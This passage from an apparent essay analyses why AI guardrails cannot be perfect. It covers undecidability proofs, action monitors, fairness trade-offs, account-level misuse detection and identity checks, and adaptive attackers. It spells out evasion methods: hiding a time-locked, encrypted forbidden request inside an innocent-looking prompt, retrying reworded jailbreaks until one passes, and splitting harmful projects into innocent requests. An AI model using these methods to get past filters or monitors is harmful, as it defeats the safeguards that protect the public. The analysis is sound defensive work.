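For a machine, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs or actions. Every string a model could produce is either in the set or outside it. For an agent, the set contains sequences of actions, such as opening a customer's file and then emailing it to a stranger. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule for defining the set. Syntactic rules restrict a message's form, such as a ban on slurs from a given list, while semantic rules restrict its meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to do something illegal.

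A set can be well defined even though nobody can reliably tell what belongs to it. Mathematicians call a set of strings decidable if some procedure, however slow, always finishes and correctly determines whether any given string is in the set. The set of messages that contain the word "bomb" is decidable, because a program can search each whole message for it.

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure answers this question for every program. Suppose a checker always predicted correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will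 loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

### The guard theorem

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from November, applies this kind of result to guardrails. It models a guard as any program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a guard can block everything or pass everything. The paper's central theorem is that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

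Half of the proof is immediate. If some procedure decides which outputs are forbidden, the developer can use that procedure as the guard.

For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so they first try each combination of a prompt and a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) in a fixed order until one produces the string. The search must succeed eventually, because the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the guard, which answers correctly. This procedure works for any string and always finishes, so the policy is decidable.

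If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would be exact. So a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A cleverer guard has the same limit, even if it is a language model, because a language model is also a program.

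The theorem by Amer and colleagues builds on older results, as they acknowledge, so it matters little that their paper is a preprint. Cohen showed in 1987 that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filtering a language model's output is undecidable when the output describes a program. The new theorem covers any policy and also shows when an exact guard exists.

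### From banned phrases to a reader's actions

How much this matters depends on which policies are decidable, and Amer and colleagues work through a series of them. The easiest is a list of banned phrasings, which a simple program can enforce exactly by reading the message once, taking one step per character. Such rules can include a little context, such as forbidding a word unless a certain other word comes straight after it. But a list like this does little to stop the fraudster who writes to pensioners, because a false debt letter can be written entirely in phrases that honest ones use.

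The next policy forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, where arithmetic means statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication. This policy is undecidable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no machine can list all the true sentences without also listing false ones. An exact guard would make such a list possible, since a computer could check every sentence in turn and keep those that the guard passed.

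Restricting the subject can make truth decidable. Arithmetic without multiplication is decidable, for example. A chatbot's answer about a child's medicine is too, once software has extracted the drug, the child's weight and the dose. A published reference has a finite number of entries, so the software can check the dose against them without a general test for truth.

What a program does when it runs is harder to judge. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour breaks a rule, unless the rule permits all programs or forbids all of them. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions a program takes, because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

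*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that tests even numbers one after another and opens a safe if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or refuted it. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless. The safe stayed shut in Pérez-Acle's tests of up to a million steps, but those tests can't rule out that it opens later. A gatekeeper who could certify from the program's text that it is harmless would have proved the conjecture.

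The last policy forbids messages that lead a reader to do something harmful. Amer and colleagues imagine an ideal reader who carries out any program written into a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. A guard would have to judge the program to judge the message, so this policy is undecidable too. No pensioner reads letters this way, and Amer and colleagues note that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion". It therefore doesn't explain why it is difficult to predict whether a pensioner will believe a letter.

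### Watching actions instead of reading text

An action monitor can intervene while a program runs, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action.

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its shared drive and forbids it to delete files. The agent writes a script that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and deletes the accounts folder if it finds one. Reading the script beforehand can't establish whether it will ever delete anything. But a monitor between the script and the operating system can let the script read, copy and rename files while blocking any deletion. The monitor steps in only if the script finds an exception and tries to delete the folder, so it never interrupts a script that would have left the files alone.

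Making the list of actions complete takes care, because a program can destroy a file with the delete command, by overwriting it with nothing or by formatting the disk. The monitor also has to be able to recognise everything on the list. The company may want the agent to delete old drafts but nothing that anyone still needs. No request to the operating system shows whether a colleague needs a file, so the monitor can't enforce that rule exactly. It can enforce a ban on all deletions, but then the agent can't delete the old drafts.

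The other two conditions can also fail. If the agent can also log in to the storage provider's website, a monitor on the company's own machines won't detect what it deletes there. Detecting an action isn't enough if nothing can block it, as allegedly happened in OpenAI's training run of September 2026.

Enforcement is harder when the agent only writes the script and another computer runs it overnight. The agent then performs only ordinary file operations, and the harm lies in the file's content. A monitor that blocks delivery of harmful scripts would have to judge text again, and Amer and colleagues prove that it can't be exact if the policy on scripts is undecidable. The company can avoid this by putting a monitor on the second computer, where the deletion is again an action that software can detect and stop.

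Monitoring also works better for some kinds of rule than for others. Pérez-Acle compares a ban on a particular operation with a rule about secrets and a rule about service. A monitor can catch every violation of the ban, although it can never prove that a program won't break the ban later. The rule about secrets requires a program's published report to read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. If the two versions differ by a word, that proves a leak. But if one version ends earlier, the program may have stopped or may be slow, and waiting longer cannot settle which. The rule about service requires every customer to get an answer eventually, so even a year's wait doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may still come tomorrow. Exact monitors therefore suit harms that consist of a single recognisable act, such as a deletion or a payment, much better than harms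 that consist of what somebody could infer.

### Filters with limited time

Even a decidable rule may take too much computing power to enforce. Pérez-Acle shows that all his rules become decidable if the gatekeeper checks only a program's first T steps. But a gatekeeper that is always right must use nearly T steps on some programs, so checking them takes about as much computation as running them. A guardrail usually has to use much less, because a filter that needed as much computing power as the model would roughly double the computation for every answer.

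Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a paper accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, ask what a faster filter can do. They show that efficient filters can fail to exist even where a slower procedure would sort the prompts perfectly. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard one asks for

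r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes is believed to have no better method than squaring r, taking the remainder, and repeating this t times. More computers don't help, since each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

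For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow method takes ten squarings to reach 16. With the shortcut, the puzzle's maker multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the shortcut still takes moments, while the slow method can take as long as the maker chooses.

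In the attack, a malicious user encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt. Software that generates text chooses each word partly at random, and the user replaces those random choices with the hidden data, which also looks random, so the prompt reads like an innocent one. The model has time to recover the data, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and if the cryptographic assumptions hold, it can't tell that the prompt contains one.

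However, Ball and colleagues build a special model that looks for such puzzles. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, as when thieves took over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical. That case shows that this can happen, but one case can't establish how often it does. The theorem undermines any vendor's promise of a filter that takes little compute and protects every model without access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show that any chatbot on sale lacks a good filter.

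The paper has a similar result for filters that read outputs, where even a filter slower than the model can fail. The result applies when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that saves money by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful.

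### How much the theorems rule out

Real chatbots have a maximum output length, so the guard theorem doesn't apply to them. The outputs up to a given length form a finite set, and in principle an exact guard could be a table that lists a verdict for each. That table would be impractically large, since a model that chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from 50,000 possibilities can produce more than 10^4,698 different answers of 1,000 tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter way to compute the same verdicts. Amer and colleagues show only that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct the right guard for every length. Glukhov and colleagues made the same concession about their own argument, but added that checking what programs do is still hard in practice, as makers of antivirus software have found.

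The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in ordinary use. A chatbot could give infinitely many different answers, but a finite collection of them accounts for, say, 99% of what it produces. If someone could correctly sort that collection into permitted and forbidden answers, a guard could pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would block a permitted answer less than 1% of the time. No general method exists for the sorting, but the example shows that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some that he designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and reached the compatible conclusion that the obstacle comes from programs built to cause trouble, not from typical ones. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection when someone is searching for the exceptions.

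Vassilev (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, arguing from Gödel's theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, even when prompts have a maximum length. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which presents the 2026 journal version as mathematical support for continuously monitoring and updating AI defences. The proof doesn't establish Vassilev's claim. It shows that one particular statement is unprovable, namely that no program shorter than a certain length can print a given prompt, and this has no bearing on whether a filter can recognise the prompt as forbidden. A list of banned words is a counterexample, since software can enforce it exactly. NIST's advice to keep updating defences is still sensible, because attackers keep finding new prompts.

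When an output is defined by its meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend that regulators set a tolerable error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker. They advise against requiring that a system never produce the output, because no inspection of text can guarantee that. An absolute ban still makes sense for listed actions that a monitor can stop.

### Harms that people define differently

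A policy can be hard to compute, and people often disagree about what it should be. The position paper *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* argues that much of the difficulty of building guardrails lies in deciding what they should require. Regulations differ between countries, and data privacy may matter less inside a company than in public. Vassilev starts from the premise that good and bad information have no universal definition, so each organisation that runs a model has to write its own policy.

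People disagree about some harms much more than others. Sexual images of children are among the least disputed. Hardly anyone defends them, most legal systems ban them, and whether a picture belongs in the category depends mainly on what it shows. Some cases are still difficult, such as drawings, which some countries ban and others don't, or computer-generated figures whose age is unclear. But almost everybody agrees on the central cases, so companies in different countries can train their filters towards roughly the same target.

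The definition of disinformation is much less settled. A common one is false information spread to deceive. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation from one person and an honest error from another, and a filter usually has no access to what the person knew or intended. Whether a claim is false can also be in dispute. In early 2020, many health authorities advised the general public against wearing masks, then recommended masks within months. A filter that followed official advice would have had to reverse its classification of the same claim. Some governments also describe criticism of themselves as disinformation, so a company that wants a neutral definition can't simply take one from the law.

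Mistaken blocking also does more damage with some kinds of content than with others. If a filter wrongly blocks an innocent picture, somebody loses a picture, but if it blocks a true claim about a disease, people may miss a warning they needed. Amer and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat such losses as harmless by default. They add that a restriction might even suppress the argument that would have exposed a fault in it, though they give no case of a filter doing this.

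Disagreement about what counts as harm also makes tractability hard to measure. Two people who count different posts as disinformation will put different amounts of harm into the formula for T. A company and a critic can therefore disagree about T even when they agree on which posts the company deleted. The company can report that it removed nine-tenths of the disinformation on its service, while the critic considers half of the deleted posts legitimate argument.

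### Two exact definitions of fairness

A more precise definition doesn't necessarily end such a dispute. Some US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated one such tool, COMPAS, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, which was also true.

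Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her data covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. For any tool that labels people as high-risk, four quantities obey the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The share of a group that reoffends is p. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly labels high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

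Her reoffending rates can be combined with a hypothetical tool that finds two-thirds of the reoffenders in each group and is right about two-thirds of the people it labels high-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Labelled high-risk | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 340 | 260 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 170 | 130 |
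| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 34.7% | 21.3% |

A high-risk label means the same thing for Black and white defendants, as Northpointe wanted. But a Black defendant who would not have reoffended is about 1.6 times as likely as a white one to get the label. ProPublica objected to this kind of gap.

Suppose the developer then improves the tool for Black defendants, so that it wrongly labels only 104 of them and still finds the same 340 reoffenders. The false positive rate is now about 21% in both groups. But a high-risk label is right 77% of the time for Black defendants and 67% of the time for white ones, so a judge who treats every high-risk label the same is treating different risks as equal. People who define the harm as unequal false positive rates would say that the change removed it, and give it a T of 1, but by Northpointe's definition the change created a harm.

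Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) independently proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, for tools that give each person a probability. They wanted a score of 30%, for example, to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in every group. They also wanted the average score among reoffenders to be the same in every group, and the same for people who don't reoffend. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the tool predicts perfectly. It can approximately meet them only if one of those two situations approximately holds.

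Both definitions of fairness are exact, and a computer can check either from a table of results, so undecidability isn't an obstacle here. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. An engineer can show a court the drawbacks of each definition, but somebody else has to choose between them. The choice would remain without the software, because the same conflict arises when people assign the scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out.

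## Whether the system can see that a request is harmful

A program with access to a creditor's accounts could quickly recognise a fraudulent debt letter. The chatbot that writes the letter has only the request, and a fraudster can leave out anything that would reveal the fraud.

### Context the model never receives

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is safe depends mostly on where and how somebody uses it, so it can't be determined by examining the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she needs to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, which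 the attacker prepares elsewhere and never shows to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse all requests for emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. Even if a developer trained a model that never stated a falsehood, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. For example, he could post a correct summary of a report about one patient who died after a vaccination and leave out the millions who didn't. They cite research that found true but misleading content on social media to be about fifty times as influential as false content in increasing vaccine hesitancy. If that is right, a truthful model would do little about this harm.

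A recent campaign worked in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators probably in China used ChatGPT to write short comments blaming data centres for rising American electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted the comments beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. Many Americans sincerely hold this opinion. The operators deceived readers by posing as Americans, which can't be detected from the text of a comment. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in data centres, found that most of the posts attracted little or no engagement.

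Honest users leave out context too. A parent who asks about a dose may forget to give the child's weight, but the chatbot can ask for it, and the parent has good reason to answer truthfully. If the chatbot asks a fraudster whether a debt is real, he will say yes. Missing context is therefore a much bigger obstacle to preventing misuse than to preventing mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay focuses mainly on misuse, and they accept that studying the model itself makes sense when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice.

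### What each side has to assume

Even within misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anybody does with them, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Training a model to refuse requests for either is useful because the harm is in the output itself.

Detecting such images can take little context. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 child-safety reports from the company to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614, or 84%, came from hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The software needs no information about the user's intentions. Only 193 reports concerned matters such as grooming and trafficking, which are harder to recognise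 from a single file. These figures count only what Anthropic found, so they don't show how much it missed.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objected that the essay's claim was too broad. He agreed with several of its points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding product or setting. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

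The essay's argument applies to a particular misuse only if the same request can serve both honest and harmful ends, the user can hide the facts that would distinguish them, and refusing everyone would block too much honest use. All three conditions hold for marketing emails. The first fails for child abuse images, because no request for them is honest. With intimate images of adults, a model can't verify consent, but many developers are willing to refuse all such requests.

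Narayanan and Kapoor's title is justified only if the three assumptions hold for nearly all misuse. O'Keefe needs only one important harm for which any assumption fails, and their essay includes one. His claim is therefore much easier to defend but less informative, because "sometimes" doesn't specify when a developer can rely on the model. A developer can find that out by checking the assumptions for each harm.

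Some users openly state the facts that show a request is harmful. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but it later polished the user's status reports on the same campaign. So the model could recognise a harmful plan when the user described one, but its refusal didn't stop the campaign or prevent the user from getting other help with it.

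Narayanan and Kapoor say that to be sure a model couldn't help a bioterrorist, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. That follows if the aim is certainty, but a developer who only wants to reduce the risk could refuse the much smaller set of questions that are most directly about making a weapon. However, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that a person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

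Part of the dispute is about what counts as the model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as agents that screen incoming emails, using 10 strategies for writing their standing instructions. The share of phishing emails that got past a single model depended strongly on those instructions and was under 1% at its lowest. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the same weights gave different levels of safety. The software engineer Jeffrey Snover similarly complains that "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is only a component of one (reported by the Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

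But a reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology pointed out that a model's properties can make it unsafe even if they are not enough to make it safe. A model can be misaligned without a malicious user, so the essay's argument about hidden human intentions gives no reason to stop examining models for misalignment.

### The cost of refusing everyone

When a safeguard can't tell honest requests from harmful ones, stopping one kind means stopping some of the other. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They warn that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and they propose two ratios for judging whether it is worthwhile:

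Value Ratio = total harm from misuse / total value of legitimate use

Targetedness Ratio = percentage cut in that harm / percentage cut in that value

One sentence in the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio as the inverse of this version, but the paper's formula and conclusions use this one. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, ignoring running costs.

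In the invented fraud ring example from earlier, once the ring had adapted, the filter prevented 30% of the £1,000,000 in yearly losses and blocked 2% of honest debt letters, so its Targetedness Ratio is 30/2 = 15. It saves £300,000 and blocks 10,000 letters, so it is worth having unless an honest letter is worth more than £30 on average to the person who wanted it. In its first week the filter stopped 80% of the losses, and at that rate the break-even value would have been £80. A company that never measured again would overestimate how much inconvenience its filter could justify.

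Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on a model to be fairly blunt, because the model is far from the eventual harm and has little information about it. In their example of filters on image generators, someone who wants a violent picture can get around a word filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while such a filter might block a swimmer who asks about breaststroke. Defences closer to the harm can use more information, but they may come too late.

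Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting the model when the potential harm is very large and later defences are weak. In 2021, two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery system, and within a few hours on a 2015 laptop it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such systems only through a controlled service that blocks compounds above some level of toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who work on antidotes. The software can compute a compound's predicted toxicity from the output, unlike the harmfulness of a phishing email.

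Restrictions also affect people who never use the model. If academics lose access, the public loses some of the scrutiny they would have provided. But blocking misuse can make a technology more valuable to its honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as many spam emails if companies didn't invest in stopping them.

### A filter with a million users

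Misuse is usually rare compared with legitimate use, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it flags. In an invented example, a chatbot has one million accounts that each make 50 requests. A hundred of the accounts belong to abusers, who each make 10 harmful requests. A filter that flags 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

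The filter catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,999,000 requests, or about 50,000. The company therefore gets nearly 51,000 flags, of which under 2% are correct.

This filter's Targetedness Ratio is 95/0.1 = 950, which is excellent. But if the company blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. That would be clearly justified if it kept a pathogen from a terrorist, but could easily be unjustified if it only prevented minor abuse.

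Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the company can identify harmful use much more easily by judging an account after the fact than by judging each request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating or restricting users who repeatedly produce suspicious text.

Suppose the company reviews only accounts with three or more flags. Each abuser makes 10 harmful requests, each with a 95% chance of being flagged, so the review finds nearly all 100 abusers. An innocent account is reviewed only if the filter wrongly flags at least three of its 50 requests. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the filter wrongly flags any particular three requests is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. There are 19,600 ways to choose three requests out of 50, so the overall chance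 is about 19 in a million. The company therefore reviews about 19 innocent accounts along with the 100 abusers, and about 84% of the accounts it reviews belong to abusers.

Real filters may be less accurate than this invented one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared commercial filters with general-purpose language models. GPT-4 performed best, detecting 86.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. Many of the specialised filters missed even blunt requests for dangerous help. With GPT-4's error rates, the company in the example would get about 750,000 false alarms, and about 39,000 innocent accounts would reach three flags. Raising the threshold to six flags would reduce that number to about 100 while still finding nearly all the abusers. These figures are only a rough guide, because ordinary traffic differs from a test set and newer models may do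 better. They suggest that counting flags across an account can make up for a fairly mediocre filter, as long as its mistakes are independent.

A filter's errors are not independent, because people ask about the same things repeatedly. A virologist might ask about viral proteins every day, and if the filter misclassifies one of her questions as a weapons question, it will probably misclassify the next one too.

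Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to researchers like her, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of their requests. The researchers generate 10,000 false alarms and the other innocent accounts generate 40,000, so the total is the same as before. But a typical researcher now gets 10 flags, and nearly all 1,000 reach the threshold of three. The company reviews about 1,100 accounts to find its 100 abusers, so 9% of the accounts it reviews belong to abusers, instead of 84%.

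The filter's misses can also cluster. It fails to flag 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If all 50 come from five abusers who write in a language it handles badly, reviewers who look only at flagged requests will never find those five people.

Some defences may be able to avoid flagging honest heavy users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence against people who copy a model by asking it large numbers of questions. It gives each session a suspicion score and acts when the score reaches 0.6. The researchers simulated four kinds of heavy but honest medical user, and none of them triggered it. However, the simulated students revising for exams came close to the threshold, with one in twenty of their scores at 0.57 or higher. Real specialists may also behave less predictably than simulated ones.

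### What developers find in accounts

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned. In several cases, the context that was missing from a single request turned up elsewhere.

Sometimes the evidence that a request was harmful was elsewhere in the same account. The people behind the data-centre comments had also uploaded a document to ChatGPT describing their plans to influence public opinion and evade detection by social media platforms. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts behind a front organisation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it. A filter looking for propaganda would have found little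 in these accounts, but the internal reports described the operation.

In other cases, the evidence came from outside the chatbot. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a user who registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The model in Narayanan and Kapoor's example lacks this kind of information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Scammers in Cambodia had used ChatGPT to translate messages and write to people they met through fake dating profiles. The lead was valuable because many honest people ask for the same kinds of help, and WhatsApp could observe a part of the fraud that OpenAI couldn't.

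One suspicious item can also lead investigators to many others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts uncovered a self-described expert community with a website of copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably.

All of this evidence is self-reported. OpenAI (2025) says that it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a company chooses which cases to publish and can't report abusers it never noticed. The cases are good evidence that account-level detection can work, but very weak evidence of how often it does. Detection may also come after much of the harm. OpenAI estimates that the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, but says that the full financial losses are unknown, which makes it impossible to calculate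 T, the share of the harm that the bans prevented.

Ban totals don't help much either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. According to its support pages, Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons that need not involve harm, such as signing up from a country where it doesn't offer its service.

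In the same half-year, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is the false positive rate, because people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal, and those who do appeal probably have better cases than average. The overturned bans still show that mistaken bans affect tens of thousands of people, who lose the whole service and not just one answer.

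### Identity checks

One person can hold several accounts. In the invented example, an abuser who spreads his ten harmful requests over five accounts gets at most two flags on each and never reaches the threshold. If the company checked who its customers were, it could add up his flags. Anderljung and Hazell suggest "Know Your Customer" checks like those used by banks. An AI developer would check its users against lists of known scammers, possible terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions.

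Identity checks could also make bans last longer, because a banned user can return more easily if a new account needs only a new email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that offended repeatedly. Users also have more reason to fear prosecution if the company can identify them. The virologist could use a check to prove where she works, and the company could consider that when her later requests are flagged. Some developers similarly vet security professionals before giving them fuller access.

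But a user's name doesn't reveal what the user intends. A fraudster with no record will pass an identity check, and so will one with a borrowed or stolen identity. The operators of the data-centre campaign were already using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on users in China. The Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT itself to make images of forged passports. OpenAI doesn't say that they used these to pass an identity check, but a company that accepts a photograph of a passport as proof should expect forgeries.

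Identity checks also reduce honest users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some will stop asking if they have to give their names. A dissident may have good reason to fear that a government will demand the records. Anyone who steals the records gets people's names along with their private questions. Account reviews already reduce privacy in a similar way, even without identity checks, because somebody has to read the conversations of innocent people whom the filter flags.

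Other people lose access altogether. Some have no valid identity document, and others can prove who they are but can't show that they have a good reason to ask. A virologist at a university can point to her employer, while an independent researcher or a student may have nobody to vouch for them. Such checks could easily favour established institutions in rich countries, even if nobody intended that.

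A company can reduce this burden by checking only some of its users. In the example with 1,000 researchers, it could ask for identification only from the roughly 1,100 of the million accounts that reach three flags. This is reasonable for dangerous biology, where relatively few people need the most sensitive answers and many of them have an employer who can confirm their work. It is much less useful against fraudulent letters, because almost anyone may need to write about a debt. The company would have to check nearly all its customers, and it still wouldn't know whether the money was owed.

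## Harms with an adversary who adapts to the safeguard

Parents who ask a chatbot about a dose aren't trying to get a wrong answer, so if it errs in 1% of conversations, about one parent in a hundred gets a wrong dose. But a fraudster can keep rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through, so a filter that misses 1% of such requests might fail against almost every patient fraudster.

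An attack is adaptive if the attacker uses the safeguard's responses to choose what to try next. In a static attack, the attacker prepares the prompts in advance and sends them regardless of how the safeguard responds.

### Average error and expected loss

Amer and colleagues give a formula for the least harm that adversaries can be expected to cause. Let α be the chance that a given use of the system comes from an adversary, σ the chance that this adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is at least

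α × σ × λ

however low the guard's average error is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers 50 million requests a year and 1,000 of them come from fraudsters, so α is 0.00002. Half of the fraudsters' requests get through (σ = 0.5), and each success costs a pensioner at least £2,000. The expected loss is then at least 2p per request, or £1,000,000 a year. If the filter makes no other mistakes, it is wrong about only 500 of the 50 million requests, so the company could truthfully advertise it as 99.999% accurate.

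The bound assumes that no use has a negative loss, so the benefits of honest letters can't offset the fraud. It also applies to rules that a program could in principle enforce exactly, since a real filter may still have a fault that someone can find. If a guard blocks every forbidden output, σ is 0, but a σ of 0 against one adversary doesn't prove that the guard blocks them all, because a better adversary may get one through.

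Amer and colleagues assume the three quantities rather than estimate them. Red teams can try to measure σ. The other two depend on who uses the system and what it can do, so the same filter might be good enough for a recipe assistant but far too weak for a model that can break into computer networks.

### Three hundred tries

If a filter fails on 1% of tries and each try is independent, the chance that it stops 300 tries in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An attacker who makes 300 tries therefore has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Making that many tries might take a person a day or two and a script a few minutes.

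Now suppose the company also watches for failed attempts, and each one carries a 5% chance of a lasting ban. On any try, the attacker gets through with a probability of 1%. He fails and loses his account with a probability of 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%. Otherwise he tries again. His chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.17

The filter itself is no better than before, but the attacker's chance has fallen from 95% to 17%.

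This calculation assumes that he can't open new accounts. With five accounts his chance rises to 60%, and with sixteen it is back to about 95%. A ban is therefore roughly as effective as new accounts are hard to get, which is the best argument for identity checks.

The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. If all 300 tries are variations on one idea that the filter recognises, they may all fail. But an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so his chances improve. He may also be able to practise on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban him. Once he has a prompt that works, the 1% no longer applies, because he can reuse the prompt until the company notices. If it is a universal jailbreak, he can use it for other requests too.

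### How long experts need

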